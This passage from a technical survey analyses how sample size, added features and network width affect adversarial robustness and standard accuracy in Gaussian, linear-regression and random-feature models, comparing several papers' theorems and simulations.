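Chen and colleagues study how much adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, and how this effect changes with the number of training examples, n. In their Gaussian model, each coordinate of an input has mean yμ and standard deviation σ, and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε. The loss, −y⟨w, x⟩, keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident, so they keep every weight between −W and W to stop it from falling without limit.

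These choices let us solve the problem one coordinate at a time. Let u be the average of yx over the n training samples. Then u is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. Ordinary training maximises wu, so it sets the weight w to W when u is positive and to −W when u is negative. Adversarial training maximises wu − ε|w|, so it gives the same weight when |u| is above ε and zero otherwise.

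The two models differ only when u lies between −ε and ε. Chen and colleagues' cross generalization gap, the standard risk of the robust model minus that of the ordinary one, is therefore

$$W\mu\,\big[P(0<u<\varepsilon)-P(-\varepsilon<u<0)\big]$$

for each coordinate. With very few samples, u is so scattered that the two probabilities nearly cancel. As n grows, u settles near μ. If ε is less than μ (a weak adversary), the gap rises at first, because u is more often positive but still often below ε, and then falls to zero. With σ = 2μ, it peaks at about 14 samples when ε is half of μ, at 24 when ε is 0.9μ and at 42 when ε is 0.99μ. If ε exceeds μ (a strong adversary), the gap grows with every sample towards a positive limit.

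Chen and colleagues prove the same pattern for a Bernoulli model, in which each coordinate is yθ with probability (1 + τ)/2 and −yθ otherwise. The mean θτ replaces μ. The gap oscillates with n because an average of two-valued variables takes only discrete values. The oscillations shrink like 1/√n around a curve with the same two regimes.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2021) studies the standard risk of the robust model alone, instead of comparing it with that of an ordinary model. For the Gaussian model with the linear loss, its theorem has three regimes. Against a weak adversary, more data always lowers this risk. Against a medium one, with ε a little below μ, the risk falls, rises and falls again, which is double descent in the number of samples. Against a strong one, the risk eventually rises with every further sample.

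The medium regime does not seem to follow from their definitions. The solution above gives a standard risk per coordinate of

$$-W\mu\,\big[P(u>\varepsilon)-P(u<-\varepsilon)\big].$$

When ε is below μ, each extra sample raises the first probability and lowers the second, so the risk falls throughout. Chen and colleagues' theorem has a related mismatch, since it gives the limit of the gap against a strong adversary as 2Wμ per coordinate, while the formula above gives Wμ. Both published results would follow if adversarial training flipped the weight to the opposite extreme whenever |u| is below ε, but a weight of zero does better on the stated training objective. With this correction, the cross generalization gap still rises and then falls. The double descent needs other support, some of which comes from simulations with a different loss, described below.

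### Growing gaps on the way to the frontier

Neither paper measures the distance to the optimal frontier, and under a strong adversary their measures move in the opposite direction to that distance. Suppose there is a single coordinate, with μ = 1, σ = 2, W = 1 and ε = 1.5. The lowest possible adversarial risk is zero, which the model reaches by setting its weight to zero, making it useless for prediction. The formulas above give the robust model's expected risks as follows.

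| Samples | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| 16 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| 64 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The standard risk gets worse because the learner is approaching the lower-right end of the frontier. The model there is the most robust, but with an attack this strong it is also useless. More data raises the standard risk only because it helps adversarial training reach its objective. Further data would not fix this, so a designer who wants more accuracy should train at a smaller radius.

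Against a weak adversary, the frontier for this loss is a single point where every weight equals W, and both training methods converge to it. The temporary rise in the cross generalization gap means that ordinary training converges faster. The robust model also improves with every sample.

### Other losses

Training a classifier with a linear loss and bounded weights is unusual. The weights jump between zero and their limits, whereas most methods shrink them gradually, and the loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. Min and colleagues therefore tried several alternatives.

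They could prove a result for the error rate itself only in an artificial case, which they call the Manhattan model. The inputs lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier is a step function whose height can vary by column. Adversarial training pushes the step away from every training point by ε. If ε exceeds 2μ, the step passes beyond the opposite point in the same column and misclassifies it. Each newly sampled column adds an error, so the standard error rises with the sample size n. If ε is below 2μ, there are no errors at any sample size.

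The simulations used more familiar models. In one, the classes were one-dimensional Gaussians with μ = σ = 1, and training chose the threshold that minimised the number of errors. More data helped at radii up to 0.5 (after the first three samples) and hurt at radii above the signal. Between 0.7 and 1.0, the error rose and then fell as data were added, so an intermediate regime does occur with this loss. For a support vector machine, which uses a hinge loss and a ridge penalty, more data began to hurt at a radius between 0.5 and 0.7, although the class means were 1 in each coordinate. The weak and strong regimes therefore also occur with losses other than the linear loss, but the boundary between them depends on the loss.

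Another of Chen and colleagues' conclusions, about the sign of the cross generalization gap, does depend on the loss. In both classification models, they prove that the gap is never negative, so adversarial training never improves standard accuracy. In one-dimensional linear regression with squared loss and Gaussian inputs, they find that the gap is minus infinity with one sample, because least squares can divide the label noise by an input close to zero. The gap then grows with n, even at a radius of 0.05. Both findings fit the exact results for regression.

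### What unlabelled data can repair

The strong-adversary results describe a tradeoff that would remain even with unlimited data. Researchers disagree about whether image classification has such a tradeoff. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that one exists in a simple model and argue that networks behave similarly in practice. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, find that the classes in real image datasets are well separated, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. They attribute the tradeoff seen in practice to training methods and poor generalisation. Even if such a classifier exists, though, the available sample may not be enough to learn it.

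*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) isolates that possibility in linear regression without label noise. The true weights have zero standard and adversarial risk, and the learner takes the smallest-norm solution that fits its data. A version of the paper's three-coordinate example shows how correct information can make a learner worse. In this version, the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the single training input is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean zero, and the first two have variances of 1 and 10. Ordinary training returns (0, 0, 1), which has a standard risk of 1.

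If the attacker can now turn (0, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 0), whose true label is also 1, fitting both points gives (½, ½, 1). This model is immune to the attack, but its standard risk is 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. The smallest-norm rule split the new weight equally between two coordinates, which put error on the one that varies most. Raghunathan and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training points and their alterations together determine every weight. The damage therefore requires both more parameters than the data can determine and a norm that ignores how the inputs vary.

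Unlabelled inputs supply the missing information about how inputs vary. Robust self-training trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label a large set of new inputs, and then runs adversarial training on both sets. In the linear problem, this means choosing, among the models that fit the labels and resist the attack, the one whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the example, that model is (10/11, 1/11, 1), with a standard risk of 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the resulting model never has a higher standard risk than the ordinary model, and that its adversarial risk equals its standard risk. The proof assumes noiseless labels, unlimited unlabelled data and attacks that never change the true label.

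They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 500,000 extra unlabelled images and a maximum-norm attack of 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

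The extra images improved both the standard and robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network. The tradeoff shrank but remained, as adversarial training still lowered standard accuracy by 4.6 points relative to ordinary training when both methods used the unlabelled images, compared with 7.9 points when neither did. At smaller radii, robust self-training had a lower standard error than ordinary training at every size of labelled set, but only robust self-training used unlabelled images in that comparison. Clarysse and colleagues doubt that such remedies would work against directed attacks, which weaken every useful feature, and leave the question to future experiments.

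### Shortage of data or surplus parameters

In Clarysse and colleagues' theorem, as in the regression model, the effect of n and p depends on their ratio, so discarding half the samples does about as much harm as doubling the dimensions. Unlike in the regression model, the added dimensions are noise that the attacker cannot alter. They still raise robust error because they give the learner more ways to separate a small sample by chance. This is a clearer case of harm from surplus parameters than anything in the regression model, though adding samples would remove the harm just as well as reducing parameters.

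The models of Chen and Min show that sample size can matter when the ratio of parameters to samples does not. Each coordinate's weight depends only on that coordinate's data, so with identical coordinates the gap peaks at the same n however many parameters there are. The peak depends on n relative to (σ/μ)², which compares the noise in each coordinate with its signal.

The experiments on photographs are the strongest evidence that a shortage of data matters, because the network stays the same while the data change. Adversarial training began to help against the lighting attack at about 200 images, when the ResNet50, with more than 20 million parameters, still had over 100,000 parameters per image. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, however, so 200 understates the number of images it had learned from. Robust self-training on CIFAR-10 avoids this complication, and a fixed network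 still gained accuracy and robustness from more inputs. Too little data can therefore cause much of the shortfall in a heavily overparameterised model, and more data can reduce it even when the number of parameters stays the same.

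## Exact results on adding features to a linear model

A linear model has one weight per input feature, so the only way to give it more parameters is to add features. Adding features while keeping the number of samples fixed can make the model more or less robust, depending on the attack.

### Bounding the adversarial risk

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, separate the two quantities that matter, a model's standard risk R and the dual norm ‖w‖∗ of its weights. As in the regression results above, the adversarial risk is R plus ε²‖w‖∗² plus a cross term, which is 2ε‖w‖∗ times the average absolute error. That average lies between 0 and √R for any distribution of inputs, and therefore

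$$R+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2\ \le\ R_\varepsilon\ \le\ \big(\sqrt{R}+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

The root-mean-square error under attack is at most the ordinary root-mean-square error plus ε times the weight norm ‖w‖∗. The upper bound on adversarial risk is at most twice the lower bound, so a model with a small standard risk can have a large adversarial risk only if ε‖w‖∗ is large.

The dual norm for a Euclidean attack is the length of the weight vector. For a per-coordinate attack, which may change every coordinate by up to ε, it is the sum of the absolute weights. With p features, that sum can be up to √p times the length, so the two norms can differ by a factor of 100 when there are 10,000 features. The ratio reaches this maximum when all the weights have the same absolute value, and it is about 0.8√p for weights that look like random Gaussian numbers.

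### When the norm shrinks and when it grows

Suppose the inputs have independent coordinates with variance 1, the true weights have a fixed squared length r², and the label noise has variance σ². The learner takes the smallest-norm solution that fits n samples exactly. For p greater than n, Ribeiro and Schön use a known limit for its squared length:

$$\|w\|^2\approx r^2\,\frac{n}{p}+\sigma^2\,\frac{1}{p/n-1}.$$

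The training inputs span only n of the p directions, and the solution keeps only the part of the true weights that lies in those directions. On average, that part has n/p of their squared length. Extra features also spread the fitted noise across more weights, so it adds less to the solution's length. With n = 100 and r² = σ² = 1, the solution's length falls from 1.22 at 200 features to 0.46 at 1,000 and 0.14 at 10,000.

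The sum of the absolute weights hardly falls, because the factor √p cancels the decline. If the weights are roughly Gaussian, the sum is about 13.8, 11.6 and 11.3 at the same three sizes. Ribeiro and Schön conjecture that the noise-free part of the sum averages about 0.8r√n for any p. Their simulations match this, but their proof shows only that the sum stays close to its average. The conjecture cannot hold exactly for every p, because at p = n the solution without noise is the true weight vector, whose absolute weights can sum to anything from r to r√n, but it is plausible when p is much larger than n.

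These results assume that each coordinate keeps a variance of 1 as features are added, so the input's norm grows. Many published examples instead divide the input by √p to keep its norm fixed. The weights must then be √p times as large to give the same predictions.

| As features are added | Length of the weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate keeps its variance | falls like √(n/p) | levels off |
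| The whole input keeps its length | levels off | grows like √p |

The two rows differ only in their units, and the standard risk is the same in both. An attack of size ε on the shortened inputs equals an attack of size ε√p on the original ones, so at a fixed radius in the second row, the attacker gets stronger with every added feature. A third convention divides the inputs by √(log p) to keep the largest coordinate at a constant typical size. The sum of absolute weights then grows only like √(log p).

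### Better predictions, worse robustness

Ribeiro and Schön adapt an example from Tsipras and colleagues in which many weak features together predict the label. The label y is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each of the p features equals y/√p plus independent noise with standard deviation 1/√p, so the typical length of the input does not depend on p. A model that gives every feature the weight 1/√p predicts y plus averaged noise, and its standard risk is 1/p.

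The weight vector has length 1, but its absolute weights sum to √p. The table gives the risks for attacks of size 0.01, using the earlier exact formula for Gaussian errors with the dual norm instead of the Euclidean norm. In the last column, the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1/√p, which stays in proportion to the coordinates' size.

| Features | Standard risk | Euclidean attack, 0.01 | Per-coordinate attack, 0.01 | Per-coordinate attack, 0.1/√p |
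|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 1.02 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.010 |

As features are added, the standard risk tends to zero while the adversarial risk in the fourth column grows without limit. At 10,000 features, the model predicts almost perfectly without an attack, but under this attack its risk is already slightly above 1, which is the risk of a model that always predicts zero.

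Much of this harm comes from the problem rather than the learner. For a linear model to respond fully to y, the absolute values of its weights must sum to at least √p, however it distributes them. The optimal frontier therefore gets worse as features are added, and the lowest adversarial risk that any linear model can reach rises from 0.035 at 100 features to 0.90 at 10,000 and 1.00 at a million. The frontier gap also grows, because the predictor does not shrink its weights to account for the attack.

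The last column shows how strongly the results depend on the attack radius. Ribeiro and Schön point out that several influential examples combine a per-coordinate attack with inputs of constant Euclidean length, often implicitly. This mismatch causes the most extreme growth in adversarial risk. When the attack scales with the coordinates, extra features reduce the adversarial risk in this example.

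The same contrast appears when the model learns its weights. Ribeiro and Schön simulated a latent-variable model, in which the label depends on 20 hidden quantities and each feature is a noisy mixture of them. With 200 training samples, the standard risk and the risk under Euclidean attack both fell steadily as they added features beyond the interpolation threshold. The risk under per-coordinate attack grew in proportion to p when the input length was fixed, and stayed roughly constant under the √(log p) convention.

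### Matching the norm in training

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, explain why interpolation can give robustness against one attack and not another. They prove that when a linear model can fit every label, adversarial training below a certain radius returns the interpolating solution with the smallest dual norm. Training against Euclidean attacks gives the solution of smallest length, and training against per-coordinate attacks gives the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The threshold radius was √2 in the earlier example with the single sample (1, 1).

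Ordinary gradient descent from zero weights also finds the solution of smallest length, so it gives the same result as adversarial training against a Euclidean attacker. In simulations with 60 samples, the threshold rose with the number of features. A larger threshold means that the interpolating solution remains the best defence of the training data against stronger attacks.

That does not guarantee robustness on new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues use the threshold and the adversarial training loss to bound the difference between the root-mean-square errors with and without an attack. For an interpolating model, whose training errors are all zero, their bound reduces to ε‖w‖∗, the same quantity as in the earlier upper bound. If training uses the Euclidean norm and the test attack is per-coordinate, the corresponding bound grows with √p.

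The choice of penalty also affects whether adding features makes the model more vulnerable. In the latent-variable model with inputs of fixed length, Ribeiro and Schön found that the sum of absolute weights kept growing with p under ridge regression, however strong the penalty. The lasso, which penalises that sum directly, prevented the growth, as did per-coordinate adversarial training. Every method used the same number of features, so the vulnerability of the smallest-length solution is not an inevitable result of having many parameters.

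### Many features from a single input

In the examples so far, every added feature gives the attacker another number to alter. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) avoids this complication by using a single number x between −1 and 1 as the input. The model fits a linear combination of many sine and cosine waves of x to the labels. The attacker can change only x, however many waves there are.

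In the simplest case, the n training points are evenly spaced and every label is +1. A constant function fits the data and would be perfectly robust. But some high-frequency waves, known in signal processing as aliases of the constant, also equal 1 at every training point and oscillate in between. The smallest-norm solution splits the label among the constant and its aliases. If the constant and 99 aliases were weighted equally, the constant would supply only a hundredth of the prediction.

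Narang and colleagues give the constant slightly more weight than the aliases. The fitted function then has a tall spike at each training point and lies just above zero almost everywhere else, so its sign is nearly always right, but it predicts the value 1 poorly. It also dips below zero right beside each spike, much as a truncated Fourier series overshoots next to a jump. An attacker who can move x by 1/n can reach a dip from almost anywhere.

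As the number of samples n grows, the classification error can provably tend to 0 while the error under attacks of order 1/n tends to 1. This happens even though the labels contain no noise and some of the available models are robust and fit the training data exactly. The loss of robustness comes from choosing the smallest-norm model that fits the data when there are far more features than samples. However, the attacks shrink as n grows, so the theorem does not show that such a model fails under attacks of a fixed radius.

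### Attacks that leave the truth unchanged

A large enough attack can turn an input into a real example of another class, in which case the model should change its answer. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) separates this case from true mistakes. It assumes that a true weight vector w₀ determines each label through the score ⟨w₀, x⟩. An attack is consistent if it changes the model's answer but leaves this score unchanged, and inconsistent if it changes the score.

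A consistent attack must be perpendicular to w₀, so it can change the model's score only through w⊥, the part of the model's weights perpendicular to w₀. A consistent Euclidean attack of size ε exists when ε‖w⊥‖ is at least |⟨w, x⟩|, whereas an unrestricted attack requires only that ε‖w‖ be that large. For example, if the true weights are (1, 0) and the model's weights are (0.8, 0.6), an input with a model score of 0.1 withstands unrestricted attacks smaller than 0.1 and consistent attacks smaller than 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

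In high dimensions, even a well-aligned model is vulnerable. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with typical length 1, and the component of the model's weight vector perpendicular to the truth is 0.6 times as long as the whole vector, as in the example. By the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues, a consistent attack of size 0.1 exists for 45% of inputs in 100 dimensions and for nearly all inputs in 10,000 dimensions.

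They use three measures of error:

- The robust error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under the strongest attack of any kind.
- The consistent robust error allows only attacks that preserve the true score.
- The consistent boundary error counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly before such an attack and gets wrong after it.

Any input that the model already gets wrong counts towards the consistent robust error, because the attacker doesn't need to change it. The consistent robust error is therefore the ordinary error plus the consistent boundary error. If extra features reduce the ordinary error by more than they raise the consistent boundary error, the consistent robust error falls.

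Keeping the score fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed, because an input far from the true boundary can move part of the way towards it without changing class. The consistent measures therefore understate how vulnerable a model is to attacks that preserve the label.

### How each measure changes with the number of features

Vilucchio and colleagues vary the number of features in a classification version of the latent-variable model. The label depends on d hidden coordinates, and the learner sees p features. When p exceeds d, the first d features are the hidden coordinates plus noise, and the rest are pure noise. The total amount of noise is fixed, so each feature has less noise as p grows. Adding features therefore gives the learner better information as well as more parameters. Using random mixtures of the hidden coordinates as features leads to the same behaviour.

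Unlike the attacker in the regression examples, this attacker alters the hidden coordinates, and the features change accordingly. This difference can reverse the result. In the weak-features example, changing every feature by 0.01 shifts the prediction by 0.01√p, but changing the one hidden quantity by 0.01 shifts it by 0.01 however many features there are.

Vilucchio and colleagues computed the three errors for linear classifiers in the proportional limit, choosing the best penalty and training radius for each setting. As p/n increased, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the consistent robust error fell, more steeply when there was more data. More data reduced all three errors, but no single value of p/d was best for every amount of data.

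A very simple classifier shows why these trends occur. It sets its weights to the average of yx over the training samples, which is also the direction that logistic regression approaches under a very heavy ridge penalty. Vilucchio and colleagues do not analyse this classifier, but in their data model its errors follow from a short Gaussian calculation. Let ρ be the correlation between its score and the true score, and let s and s⊥ be the shifts that an unrestricted and a consistent Euclidean attacker can cause, in standard deviations of the model's score. For p at least as large as d,

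$$\rho^2=\frac{c}{D},\qquad s=\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{c+1+d/p}{D}},\qquad s_\perp=\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{1+d/p}{D}},$$

where c = 2n/(πd) and D = c + 1 + (c + 3)d/p. The table uses n = 2,000, d = 1,000 and an attack of 1/√d, or about 3% of the typical length of the hidden input.

| Features | Ordinary error | Robust error | Consistent robust error | Consistent boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
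| 1,000 | 35.5% | 64.9% | 58.6% | 23.2% |
| 4,000 | 28.8% | 67.2% | 56.0% | 27.1% |
| 16,000 | 25.0% | 69.1% | 54.9% | 29.9% |
| Unlimited | 23.1% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 31.4% |

With few features, much of the variation in the model's score comes from feature noise, which the attacker cannot control. Adding features reduces this noise, so the score depends more on the hidden coordinates. This improves the predictions but also makes the attack more effective. Between the first and last rows, the unrestricted shift s rises from 0.71 to 1.00, while the consistent shift s⊥ rises only from 0.55 to 0.66. The gain in ordinary accuracy outweighs the increase in s⊥ but not the increase in s.

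The effect of adding features also depends on the size of the attack. At half this radius, the robust error falls from 50.2% with 1,000 features to 46.3% with unlimited features. For very small attacks, the robust error must follow the ordinary error, which falls as features are added.

### The extreme limit

Vilucchio and colleagues also derive what happens to logistic regression as p/n grows without limit while n/d stays fixed. They find that both trends eventually reverse, with the consistent robust error rising and the consistent boundary error falling. This happens because the correlation between the model's score and the true score shrinks towards zero, like √(d/p). The ordinary error then approaches 50%, and the boundary error falls because the model gives fewer correct answers that an attack could change.

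This reversal is hard to reconcile with their data model. As p grows, the noise on the hidden coordinates disappears. The pure-noise features make the training inputs closer to perpendicular, which has the same effect as an extra ridge penalty. This shrinks the weights without removing the signal, so the ordinary error should settle below 50%. The averaging classifier, an extreme case of a heavy penalty, settles at 23.1% in the table, and its trends level off without reversing. The predicted reversal therefore needs independent confirmation.

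### A test with a two-layer network

To check that the trends do not depend on a linear classifier, Vilucchio and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden units on the same kind of data. They fixed d at 1,000, raised p from 1,000 to 16,000 and used 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 samples. They trained the network in the ordinary way, with weight decay and early stopping. The attacker could move the hidden coordinates by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.05 and searched for the worst change in 50 steps from each of five random starts.

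Averaged over ten runs, the robust error and the consistent boundary error rose with p, while the consistent robust error fell. Vilucchio and colleagues attribute the fall to better accuracy on unaltered inputs, as in the linear case.

In this test, p is the number of input features, not the number of trained parameters. The first layer had 256 weights per feature, so even the smallest network had 256,000 weights in that layer for at most 4,000 samples. Every network was therefore heavily overparameterised. The experiment supports the result about adding features, but it does not show what happens when a network gets wider, because the number of hidden units never changed.

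The results on images were less uniform. These tests used pairs of classes from two standard sets of small greyscale images, with the images converted to random wave features and the labels generated by a linear classifier. The consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data.

Whether extra features help or harm robustness therefore depends on the norm that limits the attack, whether the attacker alters the features or the underlying quantities, and which errors count. In most of these models, the extra features also change the information available to the learner about the label, so their effect is not due to surplus parameters alone.

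## Exact results for random-feature networks

A random-feature network computes its p features from the d input coordinates, so it can gain parameters without gaining inputs. Widening the network gives the attacker no new coordinates to alter and the learner no new information about the label, whereas adding parameters to most of the linear models above changed one or both. Hassani and Javanmard derived the exact adversarial risk of such a network after adversarial training. In the version published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2024, they conclude that high overparameterisation can hurt robustness.

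### The data and the network

The inputs have d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The label is ⟨x, β⟩ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², where the true weight vector β has length 1. A model that always predicts zero therefore has a risk of 1 + σ², with or without an attack. The attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. When ε = 1, the attacker can shift the noiseless label by 1, which is one standard deviation.

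The network computes

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\theta_j\,a(\langle w_j,x\rangle),\qquad a(z)=\max(z,0)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The vectors wⱼ are fixed random unit vectors. The function a is the ReLU, max(0, x), minus a constant that makes its average zero. Adversarial training with squared loss fits only the output weights θ. In the proportional limit, the risk depends on the units per sample (p/n), the samples per dimension (n/d), the noise and the attack radius.

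### How the calculation works

The first difficulty is the attack, because a nonlinear network has no general formula for its worst input. But each ReLU unit is linear as long as its input keeps the same sign. In high dimensions, an attack of fixed size moves most units' inputs only slightly, so few of them change sign. The attacker therefore faces a function that is almost linear, and its slope is the sum of θⱼwⱼ over the active units, those with positive input. Hassani and Javanmard prove that

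$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|y-f_\theta(x+\delta)|\approx|y-f_\theta(x)|+\varepsilon\,\Big\|\sum_{j:\,\langle w_j,x\rangle>0}\theta_jw_j\Big\|.$$

They show that the length of the slope is almost the same for all but a vanishing share of the training inputs, so a single number L can replace it.

The second difficulty is that the features are not Gaussian. Hassani and Javanmard split each unit's output into a linear part, ½⟨wⱼ, x⟩, and a leftover uncorrelated with it. The leftover's variance is ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.091, roughly a quarter of the unit's total variance. The leftover is a fixed function of the input, but across many units it behaves like fresh random noise. More precisely, replacing all the leftovers with independent Gaussian noise does not change the adversarial risk in the limit. This is the Gaussian equivalence property. Earlier work had established similar equivalences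 for ordinary training. Hassani and Javanmard adapt the techniques of one of those proofs, which assumed a smooth function in place of the ReLU and did not cover the adversarial loss.

After these steps, the network acts as a linear model with weights v = ½Σθⱼwⱼ, plus noise from the leftovers. Its standard risk R and slope length L are

$$R=\sigma^2+\|v-\beta\|^2+0.091\,\|\theta\|^2,\qquad L^2=\|v\|^2+\tfrac14\|\theta\|^2,$$

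and its adversarial risk has the same form as in linear regression:

$$R_\varepsilon=R+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon L\sqrt{R}+\varepsilon^2L^2 .$$

Hassani and Javanmard write L using a matrix that depends on the angles between the random directions. Those directions are nearly perpendicular, so L simplifies to the shorter form used here. The term ¼‖θ‖² appears because each input activates a different half of the units, which adds a slope unrelated to the label.

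The Gaussian min-max method from the linear case finds the trained values of these quantities by reducing training to an optimisation over five numbers, which a computer solves quickly. By the main theorem, the adversarial risk of the trained network converges to the value given by that solution, for any positive attack radius and any fixed ratios of p, n and d.

The proof gives little assurance about networks of practical size because one of its error terms shrinks only like log d/d^(1/6), which is still above 2 at d = 100. So Hassani and Javanmard also trained networks by gradient descent with d = 100, n = 300 and noise variance 0.5, averaging 20 or 100 trials per point (the paper gives both figures). The simulated risks closely matched the theoretical curves at radii from nearly zero to 2.

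### How the risk changes with width

When the attack strength is near zero, the curves show ordinary double descent. The risk peaks where the number of units equals the number of samples and is lowest for an extremely wide network.

A weak attack changes the width at which risk is lowest. With three samples per dimension and no label noise, Hassani and Javanmard find that for attack radii up to 0.5, risk is lowest at a finite width above n and rises again as the network gets wider. With label noise of variance 0.5, they find the same for radii up to 0.05. More samples per dimension favour narrow networks more strongly. At radius 0.1, one set of risk curves rises over the whole range of widths when there are 100 or 1,000 samples per dimension. Another set has its minimum below n when there are 10 or more samples per dimension.

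Under a strong attack (radius 1 or more), the risk starts at 1 + σ² for a very narrow network, climbs to a peak above p = n, and then declines. The peak moves towards wider networks as the attack gets stronger. At every width and all three noise levels tested, the trained network did worse than a model that always predicts zero.

### Comparison with the best linear predictor

Hassani and Javanmard do not plot the best achievable risk, so their curves alone cannot show how much of the damage comes from the learner. In the formulas above, the output weights enter both R and L through ‖θ‖², which can only increase them. So whatever its output weights, the network has at least as much adversarial risk as the linear predictor with weights v. The adversarial risk of the best linear predictor is therefore a lower bound at every width, and the curves can be compared with it.

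By the argument in the linear regression section, that predictor is cβ for some c between 0 and 1. Its adversarial risk is

$$\sigma^2+(1-c)^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon c\sqrt{\sigma^2+(1-c)^2}+\varepsilon^2c^2 .$$

The table gives the minimum over c for noise variance 0.5, where predicting zero has a risk of 1.5.

| Attack radius | Best c | Best linear predictor | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
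| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.619 | 0.623 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.137 | 1.314 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.499 | 2.628 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.500 | 6.757 |

Given these numbers, the result for strong attacks is less surprising. At radius 1, even perfect knowledge of β would improve on predicting zero by only 0.001, so almost anything the network learns makes it worse than predicting zero. The failure is still due to the learner, because adversarial training could have set the output weights to zero. But at this noise level, the failure does not show that the network missed a useful solution.

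Without noise and at radius 1, the best linear predictor uses half the true weights and has a risk of 0.90, compared with 1.00 for predicting zero. The trained network's risk stays above 1.00 at every width, so it exceeds the optimum by more than 0.10.

At radius 0.1 and noise variance 0.5, there is a predictor with less than half the risk of always predicting zero. Solving the training equations numerically for the simulated case of d = 100 and n = 300 gives an adversarial risk of about 1.6 for a network of 150 units, far above the yardstick of 0.62. Part of this excess arises because 150 random units cannot accurately reproduce a linear function of 100 inputs.

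### Width moves the frontier too

Mehrabi and colleagues studied how width affects the frontier itself. Their random-feature networks had 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 units, and the target was a random quadratic function of 10 variables plus noise with standard deviation 2. For each of 15 random first layers, they minimised weighted sums of the two risks over the output weights, using 500,000 inputs to approximate unlimited data.

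As the networks got wider, both the standard and the adversarial risk on the frontier fell. The range of tradeoffs along the frontier did not shrink, so even in wide networks, more robustness meant less accuracy. The curves for different random first layers also came closer together, so the frontier depends mainly on the width and little on the network's particular random directions.

Their attacker, unlike the one above, may shift the whole distribution of inputs by up to ε in Wasserstein distance, which limits the root-mean-square shift and lets the attacker move some inputs further than others. They also calculated the adversarial risk with an approximation that holds only for small ε. Their results therefore establish which way the frontier moves, but not how far it would move under the attack that Hassani and Javanmard study.

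For that attack, we can get the answer directly from the risk formulas by minimising over all output weights instead of training on a sample. The next table gives the resulting values for noise variance 0.5. Neither paper reports them.

| Units per input dimension (p/d) | Lowest standard risk | Lowest adversarial risk at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
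| 15 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.62 |

With few units per dimension, the network needs large output weights to approximate a linear function, and these add a lot of noise from the nonlinear part of the units' output. With many units, this noise averages out, and the network can approximate any linear predictor almost exactly.

The 150-unit network in the example has 1.5 units per dimension. Its risk exceeds that of the best linear predictor by about 0.98. Of this excess, 0.33 arises because the network is too narrow to represent the target fully, and the other 0.64 or so comes from training on 300 samples. Widening the network would remove the first part. If its trained risk stayed at 1.6, its distance from the frontier would grow by 0.33 even though the network had become no less robust.

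The strong-attack results do not have this problem. At radius 1, no network with fewer than about 22 units per dimension can do better than predicting zero, and wider networks improve on it by at most 0.001. The frontier's lowest point therefore stays at about 1.50, and any rise in the trained network's risk takes it further from that point.

### Why very wide networks stop learning

The theorem implies that, for any positive training radius, the adversarial risk of the trained network returns to 1 + σ² as p/n grows without limit, because the network goes back to predicting zero. Hassani and Javanmard do not state this consequence explicitly.

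The leftovers make this possible because they differ almost independently from one training input to the next, so a network with enough units can use them to memorise each label. With very many units, it needs only tiny output weights to do so, which makes the slope L tiny and brings the adversarial training loss close to zero. Any network with a loss this low must have L close to zero, which requires the linear weights v to be close to zero. The memorised labels don't help on a new input, so the network's prediction there is close to zero.

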